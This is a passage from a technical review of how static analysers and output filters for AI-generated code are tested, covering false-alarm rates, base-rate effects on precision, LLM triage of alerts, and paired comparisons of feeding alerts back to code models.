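Whether a rule works on more than its developers' own examples is a separate question. Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing*, built a system called LLM4SAST to find out. It starts with sample programs from an analyser's test suite or documentation, on which the rule is supposed to work. A language model then rewrites each program in one of three ways:

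- It changes the code without changing what the program does. The warnings should stay the same.
- It repairs the flaw. The analyser should report nothing new.
- It adds another flaw of the same type. The analyser should keep its old warnings and may add to them.

LLM4SAST compiles and runs the new versions to discard those that don't behave as intended. If the analyser's warnings don't match the expected pattern, the researchers check the case by hand.

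The tests found 66 faults in six analysers for Java and Rust, and the tools' developers have confirmed or fixed more than 30 of them. In 35 cases the analyser missed a flaw, in 17 it raised a false alarm and in 14 it crashed. All ten faults in SpotBugs, a popular Java tool, were missed flaws. In one false alarm, LockBud correctly reported a use-after-free in its own sample program but kept reporting it after the language model had repaired the code.

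These counts show that rules can fail on close variants of their own examples, but not how often they fail in practice. They also don't show which tool is better, because LLM4SAST tried 1,863 program versions on Semgrep and 338 on SonarQube, so it had many more chances to find a fault in Semgrep.

The number of rules also says little about how many are useful on generated code. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after every line that a model wrote and interrupted the model whenever a rule raised an alert. Only 11 of the 225 rules in their set ever interrupted a model. Adding up the published results, the five most active rules account for 92% of the cases in which a rule interrupted a program:

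| What the rule flags | Programs interrupted |
|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | 231 |
| A server that listens on every network address | 187 |
| Calls to `eval` | 115 |
| Commands run through the system shell | 111 |
| Requests to web addresses computed at run time | 73 |
| The six other rules together | 63 |

Some of the unused rules could not have fired because they are for other languages. Others cover weaknesses that were unlikely to arise in these tasks. The 214 rules that never fired are therefore not necessarily broken, but the experiment provides no evidence that they work. The second most active rule flagged a network setting that BaxBench requires, so its many alerts added little security.

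*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* found a similar concentration in C and C++. Of the 170 Semgrep rules in that study, 61 were severe enough to count towards the score, and one generic rule produced 63% of the findings that counted.

### Copilot's suggestions by class, before and after the filter

Majdinasab and colleagues offer a rare class-by-class comparison involving a product with an output filter. They took Python scenarios that Pearce and colleagues had used on an early preview of GitHub Copilot and ran them on a later version. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% (209 of 572) to 27.25% (112 of 411). (The paper also gives 25.06% for the later version. That is 112 out of 447, but the suggestions in its results table add up to only 411.)

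The following table shows the total number of scenarios in each class. An asterisk marks the three classes that GitHub named as targets when it announced its filter in February 2023.

| Class | Vulnerable, early preview | Vulnerable, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded credentials* | 13 of 66 (20%) | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| SQL injection* | 33 of 57 (58%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Path injection* | 12 of 30 (40%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
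| Weakly protected credentials | 40 of 61 (66%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |
| Exposed sensitive information | 20 of 57 (35%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Wrong file permissions | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |
| Command injection | 15 of 23 (65%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Unrestricted file upload | 32 of 63 (51%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Poor input validation | 1 of 43 (2%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 4 of 39 (10%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
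| Missing authentication | 16 of 55 (29%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |
| Unsafe deserialization | 20 of 68 (29%) | 35 of 57 (61%) |

Averaging the 12 class percentages instead of pooling the suggestions gives a fall from 36% to 23%, four points more than the published figures.

At first sight, the results fit what the filter targets. The vulnerable share fell from 38% to 21% in the three named classes together, and from 36% to 30% in the other nine. The decrease in those nine came entirely from weakly protected credentials, which in these scenarios means passwords stored with a weak hash. In the remaining eight classes, the share rose from 31% to 34%.

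The filter is only one possible explanation, though. Majdinasab and colleagues treat it as already active in the version they tested, 1.77.9225, but they don't give a release date that would confirm this. GitHub's February 2023 update also brought a new version of the underlying model, which may have written safer code before any filter saw it. Weakly protected credentials were not among the named targets, yet their share fell by 59 points, the largest drop in the table. Majdinasab and colleagues note that the later version's top suggestions used more secure hashing. (Some of that drop is less encouraging. In one scenario, most of the suggestions contained errors, and the reviewers marked them as not vulnerable.)

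The measurement changed too. Pearce and colleagues had used custom CodeQL queries for hard-coded credentials and for a path injection scenario that unpacks an archive. Those queries no longer worked with the newer CodeQL, so Majdinasab and colleagues replaced them with others for the same weakness types. If the new queries detect fewer forms of hard-coded password, the count falls even if Copilot writes the same code. Majdinasab and colleagues give the change of CodeQL version as one reason for the result on credentials. In the archive scenario, vulnerable suggestions fell from 7 of 7 to 0 of 6. In the other path injection scenario, they fell only from 5 of 23 to 3 of 19.

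None of the SQL injection scenarios used a custom query, but all of the improvement in that class comes from one scenario, where vulnerable suggestions fell from 8 of 12 to 0 of 16. In the other two together, the vulnerable proportion rose from 56% to 64%. In one of those two, Copilot had to write code to record a stock purchase, using the stock's name and the quantity from a web form. It often pasted both into the text of a database command. Of its 27 suggestions, 19 were vulnerable, even though the form and the command were only a few lines apart and GitHub had named SQL injection as a target.

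Unsafe deserialization became more common in all three of its scenarios. Deserialization turns stored or transmitted data back into program objects, and some functions that do this let hostile data run code. In an example from the paper, Copilot passes text from a web request directly to `yaml.load`, which is unsafe in older versions of the library. That call is as easy to see as a hard-coded password, but the filter may have had no pattern for it, since GitHub's announcement did not mention this type of weakness.

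The increase in missing authentication is less convincing. One scenario, about changing a user's email address, accounted for 10 of the 55 suggestions in the original study and 32 of the 44 in the replication, and it had the highest share of vulnerable suggestions both times. When the three scenarios in this class are weighted equally, that share is 31% in both studies. The labels are also debatable. The paper prints one suggestion from this scenario as an example of the weakness, but the code appears to check the user's current password before changing the address.

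### Which weaknesses occur in real projects

Majdinasab and colleagues' scenarios came from a list of dangerous weaknesses, so they don't show how often Copilot's users encounter each one. In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2025) searched public GitHub projects for files whose comments or project descriptions credited an AI tool. They kept 733 files in Python and JavaScript, 672 of them from Copilot. They scanned the files with CodeQL and a second analyser for each language, then removed false alarms by hand. This left 628 weaknesses of 43 CWE types in 200 files.

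| Weakness | Share of the 628 found |
|---|---|
| Insufficiently random values | 18.2% |
| Code injection | 9.9% |
| Cross-site scripting | 9.6% |
| Command injection | 6.2% |
| Path injection | 4.6% |
| SQL injection | 4.3% |
| Hard-coded passwords and other credentials | 3.5% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 0.3% |

The three classes that GitHub named account for 78 of the weaknesses in the project code, or 12%. In the original Copilot scenarios, they made up 28% of the vulnerable suggestions. A filter that caught every weakness in those classes and nothing else would therefore have 28% recall on the scenarios and 12% on the project code. The 12% figure may be a little low, because some of the project code was written after the filter's release, and the filter could already have removed some of these flaws.

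The difference is even larger for unsafe deserialization, which accounts for 35 of the 112 vulnerable suggestions from the later version of Copilot but only two of the 628 weaknesses in real projects. The most common weakness in the projects, insufficiently random values, did not appear in the scenarios.

That weakness is usually easy to spot because the program calls an ordinary random number function instead of one designed for security. A predictable number is dangerous in a password-reset link but usually harmless in a game, and 16% of the Python files were games. Fu and colleagues checked that the weaknesses were present but not whether anyone could exploit them. Their total includes seven cases of dead code.

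The mix of weaknesses also depends on how researchers classify the findings. Fu and colleagues rejected the CWE number that Bandit had assigned to 55 of its 235 findings. For example, Bandit classifies starting a program without its full path as command injection, but they classified it as uncontrolled search path, which had 35 cases. If all 35 came from that rule, Bandit's labels would raise the count for command injection from 39 to 74 and make it the second most common weakness.

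Newer studies find different mixes:

- *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports 13,419 cases of command injection in Python code from ChatGPT and 10,908 from a second model, against 2,243 in human code. The number of different CWE types was almost the same for each, at 43 to 45, so the models mostly repeated the same kinds of flaw more often.
- *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) examines public GitHub repositories and finds differences between tools. Calls to potentially dangerous functions made up 35% of the vulnerabilities in Copilot's JavaScript but were not among the five most common types in ChatGPT's.
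- *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used Semgrep to scan 675 pull requests that AI agents had written for security-related work. The most common finding was an inefficient regular expression, which can take so long to process certain inputs that an attacker can use it to stall the program.

The samples differ in language, model, date and purpose, so none of them gives a standard mix of weakness types for testing every filter. Firouzi and Ghafari found that the mix also varied between published benchmarks and warned that this can lead to misleading conclusions.

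A scanner also determines which weaknesses can be counted. Fu and colleagues' manual review could remove false alarms but not add flaws that the analysers had missed. Their 43 types of weakness do not include missing authentication or missing authorization, although a broader category, improper access control, accounts for 2% of the weaknesses. These flaws may be much more common in generated code than that figure suggests, because most scanners cannot determine which users an application should let in.

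## False alarms, rare vulnerabilities and ignored warnings

Most tests so far used code that was likely to contain flaws. In Firouzi and Ghafari's test, for example, 39% of the programs were vulnerable. Vulnerabilities are much rarer in everyday code, so a filter mostly checks harmless code, and even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. People who see too many false alarms tend to start ignoring alerts, which is called alert fatigue.

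### How precision depends on prevalence

Suppose a filter checks a large number of snippets. Let p be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. A share p of the snippets is vulnerable, and the filter flags a share r of those, so true positives make up r × p of all snippets. The other snippets, a share of 1 − p, are secure. The filter flags a share f of them, so false positives make up f × (1 − p). Dividing the true positives by all the flags gives the precision:

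precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The effect of rarity is easier to see in the ratio of correct flags to false ones:

true positives / false positives = (r / f) × (p / (1 − p))

When vulnerabilities are rare, p / (1 − p), the ratio of vulnerable to safe samples, is tiny. Better recall can't make up for this, because recall can't exceed 100%. Raising recall from 50% to 100% only doubles the ratio of true to false alarms, while cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.05% multiplies it by 100.

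This argument is well known from intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers for break-ins, a rare event compared with normal activity. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system's performance. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging how likely an alarm is to be real without considering how rare the event is.

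### Microsoft's detector in a test and in VS Code

In *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime*, Chan, Kharkar and colleagues (2023) describe a detector they built at Microsoft that checks code as a programmer types it. The detector is a small language model trained on more than 500,000 vulnerable snippets that CodeQL had found in public repositories.

The test set had 1,006 snippets in seven languages. The 100 vulnerable ones came from pull requests that fixed a vulnerability, and the researchers checked these by hand. The other 906 were random chunks of up to ten lines from repositories where CodeQL had found no problems. The detector had 63% recall and 59% precision. It therefore flagged about 107 snippets, of which 63 were vulnerable and about 44 were false alarms, giving a false positive rate of 4.9% (44 / 906).

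Microsoft also used the detector in an extension for VS Code, its code editor. Over three months, the extension sent the detector about 6.7 million JavaScript snippets. CodeQL found about 1,284 of them vulnerable, or one in 5,200, compared with one in ten in the test set.

If the detector made errors at the same rates in VS Code as in the test, it would catch 63% of the 1,284 vulnerable snippets, or 809. It would also flag 4.9% of the rest, about 325,000 snippets. Precision would be 809 / 326,000, or about 0.25%, so about one flag in 400 would be correct.

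The table shows how precision would change with prevalence if the two error rates stayed the same.

| Share of snippets that are vulnerable | Example | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | GPT-4o's programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's test | 89% |
| 10% | Microsoft's test set | 59% |
| 1% | Invented | 12% |
| 0.1% | Invented | 1.3% |
| 0.019% | CodeQL's count in VS Code | 0.25% |

Flags can be informative even when precision is low. In the last row, a flagged snippet is still 13 times as likely to be vulnerable as an average one. That lift is much higher than any in Lunghi and colleagues' tests, despite the far lower precision.

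The 0.25% illustrates the effect of prevalence and is not an estimate of how the extension performed. Chan and colleagues point out that CodeQL's count is a lower bound, because CodeQL needs complete files from a repository and often fails on unfinished code. More than 58% of its detections came from two kinds of flaw that it can find with little context. It found others, including SQL injection, less than once in a million snippets. If the true number of vulnerable snippets were ten times CodeQL's count, precision would be about 2.4%.

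The false positive rate may not carry over to VS Code either. It comes from tests in seven languages, while the deployment figures cover only JavaScript. The rate may also be higher on ordinary code. The detector was trained on CodeQL's findings, and the "secure" test snippets came only from repositories where CodeQL found no vulnerabilities, which probably contain less code that resembles those findings.

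The extension also used a different threshold, the adjustable score above which the detector flags a snippet. Chan and colleagues report that the detector could reach up to 90% recall while flagging about 1% of the snippets, or about 67,000. Some 1,160 of those flags would match CodeQL's findings, and the rest would be a mixture of false alarms and flaws that CodeQL had missed. Precision would therefore be at least 1.7%, but the researchers say they could not measure its actual value.

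The detector flagged less code in VS Code than in the test, but its recall was higher. A stricter threshold can't explain both changes, because it would lower recall. The likely reason is that recall was measured differently. In VS Code, it was the share of CodeQL's findings that the detector also flagged. Those were mostly simple flaws, and the detector had been trained on CodeQL findings. The 63% recall on hand-checked vulnerabilities is probably a better guide to how many flaws it would catch.

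The number of flags each person sees matters, as well as the share that are false. The extension had about 100,000 daily users, so 67,000 flags in three months would be fewer than one per user. People who wrote a lot of JavaScript would have seen more, possibly several for the same piece of code, because the extension rechecked it after each keystroke. Even so, a programmer might put up with a warning that is usually wrong if it appears only a few times a year.

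### What people do with warnings

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers. All of them thought static analysis was beneficial, but the reasons for not using it included false positives and the way the tools presented warnings. Twenty interviews are enough to identify reasons but too few to show how common each one is.

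One problem with false alarms is the time developers spend reviewing them. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied an analyser that scans every commit in the advertising business of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. A developer reviews each alarm, and a second person checks any that the developer considers false. Five employees said in interviews that each review takes about ten minutes. The researchers collected 433 alarms about three common types of bug, and 328 of them (76%) were false. Reviewing each false alarm twice would have taken 109 hours in total, or about an hour for every real bug.

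The 76% share of false alarms is probably too low, because Du and colleagues left out many false alarms whose records lacked the surrounding code. With those included, the share is above 90%. Tencent accepts this because it would rather check false alarms than miss a bug. All three bug types can crash a program, but not every such crash is a security vulnerability.

Some practitioners share Tencent's priorities. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ami, Moran and others, who interviewed 20 practitioners about security analysers. Its title begins "False negative - that one is going to kill you". This is consistent with the complaints about false alarms, because a security team may worry most about missing a flaw, while the developers who have to read the warnings worry about the time they lose.

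Developers can also tell a tool to stop reporting a particular warning. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) cites a study in which 50.8% of these instructions no longer had any effect because the code had changed. These leftover instructions could later hide a real vulnerability in the same place.

### Choosing a threshold, and the difference between warning and blocking

With a lower threshold, a filter catches more vulnerabilities but raises more false alarms. In principle, the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a vulnerability is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the filter should flag any snippet with more than a 1% chance of being vulnerable. Many of the flags would then be wrong even if the filter was working as intended.

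False alarms do further harm if they make people ignore later warnings. If a filter caught 80% of flaws but raised so many false alarms that programmers acted on only half of its correct warnings, it would remove 40% of the flaws. A more selective filter that caught 60% would remove 54% if programmers acted on 90% of its correct warnings, so it would be the better filter despite its lower recall. At Microsoft, Chan and colleagues used early users' behaviour and feedback to set the detector's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of snippets.

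A model judge that only answers yes or no has no score to adjust, but changing the wording of its prompt can have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues also tested two larger OpenAI models of the time, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, on the same 1,006 snippets. The table adds the precision each detector would have if one snippet in 5,200 were vulnerable, which is the rate CodeQL found.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at one in 5,200 |
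|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, with extra training | 48% | 2.3% | 70% | 0.40% |
| Microsoft's small model | 63% | 4.9% | 59% | 0.25% |
| text-davinci-003, prompt only | 78% | 9.7% | 47% | 0.15% |
| code-davinci-002, prompt only | 98% | 87% | 11% | 0.02% |

With only a prompt, code-davinci-002 flagged nearly everything. It once reported a buffer overflow because the snippet didn't show where the program had reserved the memory. The other model behaved similarly when prompted to "identify potential security vulnerabilities". Its result in the table came from a prompt with the phrase "detect any security risks", which may have led to fewer speculative warnings. These models are long out of date, but a tester still needs to report the exact prompt, because a small change in wording can affect both error rates.

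The right threshold also depends on what happens after the filter flags code. If the filter shows a warning, the programmer decides what to do, so a false alarm takes up the programmer's time but doesn't change the code. Precision matters because it affects whether the programmer takes the next warning seriously, and a correct warning has no effect if it is ignored.

If the filter blocks code automatically, nobody can ignore a correct flag, but a false one removes good code. For an inline suggestion, that may not matter much, because the assistant can offer another, as Copilot did with GitHub's 2023 filter. If such a filter blocked 1% of suggestions and nearly all the blocked ones were harmless, the programmer would lose about one good suggestion in 100 and might not notice. If the filter showed the same flags as warnings, nearly all the warnings would be wrong. The false positive rate is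 therefore a better measure than precision of the harm done by silent blocking. But programmers who never see the blocked code can't report mistakes.

Blocking a pull request is more disruptive because it holds up finished work until someone fixes the code or overrides the filter. A team that blocks pull requests therefore usually needs either high precision, which Cursor waited for, or enough reviewers to check the alarms, as Tencent has.

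### Language models that discard false alarms

Another approach is to keep a sensitive analyser and have a language model remove its false alarms before anyone sees them. Xiong and Zhang give an example from the OWASP Benchmark. A program stores a visitor's text in a table under one name, then uses a fixed, harmless value stored under another name in a system command. CodeQL and Semgrep report command injection because they don't distinguish between the two entries. A language model that reads the code can detect that the visitor's text never reaches the command.

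Like the second layer of Meta's Code Shield, the model can lower recall but not raise it, so a test of how well the model removes false alarms also has to report how many real findings it removes.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 vary widely on both counts. In *ZeroFalse*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the data's path through the program, the relevant code and a short list of rules for each weakness type, then tested them on 58 CodeQL alerts from seven open-source Java projects. Xiong and Zhang instead let AI agents search the whole project for evidence, and tested them on 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java software. The best method in Du and colleagues' study combined a language model with static analysis of whether the program could ever reach the reported error. In *Memoir*, Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares new alerts with explanations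 of earlier false alarms.

| Study | Model | False alarms discarded | Real findings discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | GPT-5 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 0 of 23 |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 33 of 35 (94%) | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 35 (23%) | 0 of 23 |
| Xiong and Zhang, OpenHands agent | GPT-5 | 28 of 30 (93%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
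| Xiong and Zhang, OpenHands agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 (68%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Xiong and Zhang, OpenHands agent | DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 (39%) | 0 of 19 |
| Du and colleagues | Claude Opus 4 | 94% of 328 | 12% of 105 |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-4o | 98% of 328 | 25% of 105 |
| Guan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100% | 3 of 6 (50%) |

GPT-5 discarded more than 90% of the false alarms in both studies that used it. It kept all the real findings in one study but discarded two thirds of them in the other, by Xiong and Zhang. Their summary reports that GPT-5 discarded 93.3% of the false alarms, but leaves out the 12 vulnerabilities it also discarded. The difference between the studies could come from the instructions, the kinds of alert or the labels. A single annotator labelled 48 of the 50 alerts in Xiong and Zhang's sample, so some of the 12 could be labelling mistakes.

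The better result is also less certain than it looks. With 23 real findings, a system that loses one in ten on average would still keep them all about 9% of the time. The alerts also come from few projects, with 19 of the 35 false alarms from one and 11 of the 23 real findings from another.

A model's benchmark results may not carry over to real projects. In Iranmanesh and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two best models on the OWASP Benchmark, with an F1 of 0.91 for identifying false alarms. On the real projects, its F1 fell to 0.37 because it failed to filter out 27 of the 35 false alarms.

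Guan and colleagues' system reached an F1 of 98.8% for identifying false alarms but discarded half of the real vulnerabilities. About 96% of the CodeQL alerts in their collection were false, so discarding every alert would score nearly 98%. F1 can therefore be misleading here. The share of real findings that a system keeps is much more informative, though in this study that share comes from only six cases.

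Tencent's data are more reliable because they include 105 real bugs. With Claude Opus 4, the best method would reduce the 433 alarms to about 112, of which 92 would be real bugs. Du and colleagues note that recall was still below the 90% that companies expect, so people would have to keep doing some manual review. The model can also help without discarding any alarms. When it explained its verdict, reviewers needed about three minutes per alarm instead of ten.

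### Which real findings are lost

Xiong and Zhang also ran a larger test on the OWASP Benchmark. At least one of four analysers flagged 98.3% of the benchmark's 1,325 safe cases. SWE-agent, another agent framework, cut this to 6.3% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4. But the same agent also dismissed 314 (22%) of the 1,411 vulnerable cases it finished.

The losses varied greatly between weakness classes:

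| Class | Real vulnerabilities dismissed |
|---|---|
| LDAP injection and XPath injection | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie without the secure setting | 50% |
| Weak cryptography | 77% |
| Trust boundary violation | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 84% |

The last four classes account for about 290 of the 314 losses, although they contain only 27% of the vulnerable cases. In the injection classes, the agent can trace the data to see whether a visitor controls the dangerous value. A weak hash function has no such path to trace, so the agent has to decide whether the weakness matters, and it often treated the alert as advice about good practice instead of a vulnerability. The earlier MD5 example involved the same distinction.

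The overall loss of 22% is therefore a poor estimate of the loss for a particular project. The agent would remove almost no correct alerts about SQL injection, but most of those about cryptography, so the effect depends on which vulnerabilities a team is worried about. Xiong and Zhang conclude that such agents should help people decide, not suppress warnings automatically.

Their best result came from 50 alerts in five C and C++ projects, where the agent discarded 21 of 22 false alarms and lost only one of 28 real findings. The projects' vulnerabilities were fixed after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended, so the model can't have remembered the fixes. However, the sample is easier than it sounds, because at least 12 of the false alarms were about supposedly unused variables. To dismiss one of those, the agent only has to find where the program uses the variable, which is much simpler than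 showing that an attacker can't exploit a piece of code.

Accuracy on these alerts fell from 96% to 44% when the agent had no access to the project's other files. Giving the model all the files the agent had opened, but only one chance to answer, was hardly better than giving it the flagged file alone. In both cases, it identified 36% of the false alarms.

This kind of search is too slow for an inline filter. On the OWASP cases, the agent averaged nine rounds and $0.15 per alert. At that price, checking 67,000 flags would cost about $10,000. The search is more practical for pull requests, where there are fewer alerts and more time.

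Even a very good second stage can't fully compensate for how rare vulnerabilities are. If the SWE-agent system performed as well on the VS Code flags as on the OWASP cases, it would cut the 325,000 false alarms in the earlier illustration to about 21,000 and keep 629 of the 809 correct flags. Precision would rise from 0.25% to about 3%, so about 97% of the remaining flags would still be wrong.

The models in these studies were released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose fewer real findings. Researchers would have to test this separately for cryptography and other vulnerability classes that depend on judgment, because losing fewer injection flaws would barely change the total.

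### When a model obeys a wrong alert

Many filters now send their findings to the model that wrote the code, and the model may act on a false alarm that a tired programmer would ignore. Lunghi and colleagues studied this in the experiment where Semgrep interrupted a model as it wrote. After each alert, their system deleted the flagged line and everything after it, and added the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt. The prompt included an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task.

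One Semgrep alert conflicted with every BaxBench task because it warned against the network setting that the tasks require. This alert appeared in 83 cases where the model's original program, written without alerts, had worked. The models removed the required setting in 79 of those cases, and two of the three models removed it every time.

A server changed this way still starts normally, so a developer who tries it on a laptop may not notice that nobody else can reach it. A scanner would report an improvement because the alert is gone.

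Lunghi and colleagues count 38 programs that this alert broke, but the true number may be higher. If the original program was already secure, they record that the alert "did nothing", even if the new version no longer works.

The models did not always change their code after an alert. Another rule warns about requests to web addresses that the program receives while running, which many RiskyPy tasks call for. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of the programs where this rule interrupted it. It's unclear why it did so more often than after the warning about the network setting. Perhaps removing the requests would have defeated the program's obvious purpose, while the network setting looked like a minor detail.

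Even a correct alert can lead a model to break a program if the repair is difficult. When Semgrep flagged `eval`, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash produced a secure, working program in 21 of 33 cases and broke none. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 2 of 63 cases and broke 23. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one usually takes only a small change, and Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 99 of those cases and broke 6. The harm an alert does therefore depends on the model as well as on whether the alert is correct.

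False alarms were common: about half of the working RiskyPy programs that the analysers flagged were secure. A programmer could ignore those alerts and still have working code, but a model that acts on them changes code that needed no repair. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model sees them, because telling the model to ignore them was not enough. They also suggest letting the model contest an alert by explaining why the task needs the flagged behaviour, but they did not test this.

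## Comparing code with and without the filter

Recall and precision describe a filter's alerts, but users care about the final code, which also depends on how the model responds to those alerts. The model may repair the flaw, leave it in place or break the program. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiment, the analysers flagged 90 of the 96 working but insecure programs that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote for RiskyPy. Yet when the researchers fed Semgrep's alerts back to the model as it wrote, the number of working, secure programs rose only from 115 to 141 out of 219 (three for each of 73 tasks).

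### How a paired comparison works

A tester can measure a filter's effect on the final code by giving a model the same tasks with and without the filter. Some tasks are much harder to solve securely than others, so using different tasks could produce a gap even if the filter had no effect. For agents, the existing code has to be the same too. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that new code can be much less secure when the existing code is insecure.

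The oracle used to judge whether code is vulnerable has to be independent of the filter, because a model that keeps receiving a scanner's alerts tends to change its code until the alerts stop, whether or not the code is safer.

The tester also has to check the same programs for both function and security. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test. Separate totals don't solve this problem, because if 60% of programs work and 60% are secure, the share that are both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

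Suppose a model produces working, secure code for 52 of 100 tasks without a filter and for 64 with one. These invented results could break down as follows:

| | Success with the filter | Failure with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the filter | 44 | 8 |
| Failure without the filter | 20 | 28 |

Lunghi and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the 72 tasks where the result was the same with and without the filter. Of the other 28 tasks, 20 improved and eight got worse. If the filter made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 3.6% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant if this figure is below 5%. If 40 tasks had improved and 28 had got worse, the overall gain would still be 12 tasks, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

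Testing many filters makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance. If six filters all have no effect, the chance that at least one passes the 5% significance threshold is about 26%, assuming the tests are independent. Lunghi and colleagues corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence when they compared several methods.

Repeated runs are necessary because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Lunghi and colleagues used two models through online services and ran them three times, because the models' answers varied even at the setting meant to prevent this. The third model ran on the researchers' own server and gave identical answers, so one run was enough. DeepSeek's 219 pairs include repeated runs of the same tasks, so they contain less information than 219 separate tasks would, and the test may overstate how certain a gain is.

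### Twelve gains by the analysers' count, two by the oracle's

Lunghi and colleagues compared four ways of giving a model an analyser's alerts. Steering, described in the previous section, interrupts the model and puts the alert into the prompt. Comment also interrupts the model but puts the alert into the code as a comment. FDSP, an earlier method, has the model finish the program and then propose repairs based on Bandit's report, for up to five rounds. The fourth method is FDSP with Semgrep instead of Bandit.

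The table shows the results on RiskyPy in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the change in the share of programs that worked and had no alerts. The second is the change in the share that worked and were secure according to the independent judge, a language model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +25.1 / −4.1 | +47.0 / +11.9* |
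| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +28.8 / +0.5 | +12.3 / −6.8 |
| FDSP | +27.4 / −4.1 | +27.9 / −4.1 | +43.8 / +13.7* |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 | +48.4 / +9.1 |

All 12 gains are significant by the analysers' count, but only the two marked with an asterisk are significant by the judge's. Even for those two, the analysers' count is three to four times the judge's.

A test with 73 tasks can miss a real gain, and random errors by the judge would make one harder to detect. The 9.1-point gain in the last row may be one such gain. But missed gains can't explain most of the table, because seven of the ten other results were losses and one was exactly zero.

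The full experiment also included SecEvalPlus, BaxBench and two more methods, PromSec and Self-Refine. PromSec rewrites the prompt and uses Bandit to choose the best version. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its own code without an analyser. Of the 54 comparisons with an independent oracle, three showed significant gains, all for DeepSeek on RiskyPy, and seven showed significant losses.

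### How broken code can pass for success

FDSP with Semgrep cut the share of flagged programs from 74.0% to 1.4% on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. But 52.0% of its programs were unflagged and did not work. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Programs out of 73 | Without alerts fed back | With alerts fed back |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Semgrep | 54 | 1 |
| Judged secure | 35 | 51 |
| Working | 53 | 34 |
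| Working, with no alerts | 13 | 34 |
| Working and secure | 23 | 20 |

A report could cite the first, second or fourth row to claim a large improvement, but the last row shows a small loss. Although the second row uses the independent judge, it includes programs that don't work.

However, the last row makes the method look a little worse than it is. The number of programs that worked but were insecure fell from 30 to 14, though Lunghi and colleagues did not test this difference for significance. Someone who notices that a program is broken can ask for another, but may put a program with a hidden vulnerability into use. Avoiding 16 insecure programs could therefore be worth losing three good ones. The count of working, insecure programs matters even more for a filter that only blocks code, because blocking can't increase the number of good programs.

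The results on BaxBench are less favourable. Steering reduced the share of DeepSeek's applications that attackers could exploit from 32.1% to 22.2%, but it also reduced the share that worked from 65.9% to 48.0%, largely because the model removed the required network setting. The share that both worked and withstood the attacks fell significantly, from 38.9% to 28.6%.

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) found the same problem in four methods meant to make models write safer code. It tested one of them, PromSec, on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks with unit tests. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share of programs that Bandit rated secure rose from 75% to 85%, but the share that passed all their tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that passed the tests and had no alerts from any of three analysers, including Bandit, fell from 32% to 24%. Including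 Bandit should have favoured PromSec, which uses Bandit's findings.

Dai and colleagues also read some of the code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a small 2024 model, had written 146 programs that worked but had alerts. PromSec cleared all the alerts from 63 of them but broke the programs, in 58 cases by simply removing the risky code. In one example, another method left only the import statements and the function's declaration.

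### What happened after each alert

To find out what Steering did, Lunghi and colleagues examined every case in which a Semgrep rule had interrupted a program. They compared the final program with the one the model wrote for the same task without alerts, and gave each case the first label that applied:

1. **Did nothing:** the rule still raises an alert, or the original program was already secure.
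2. **Broke:** the original program worked, but the new one doesn't.
3. **Already broken:** the original program didn't work either.
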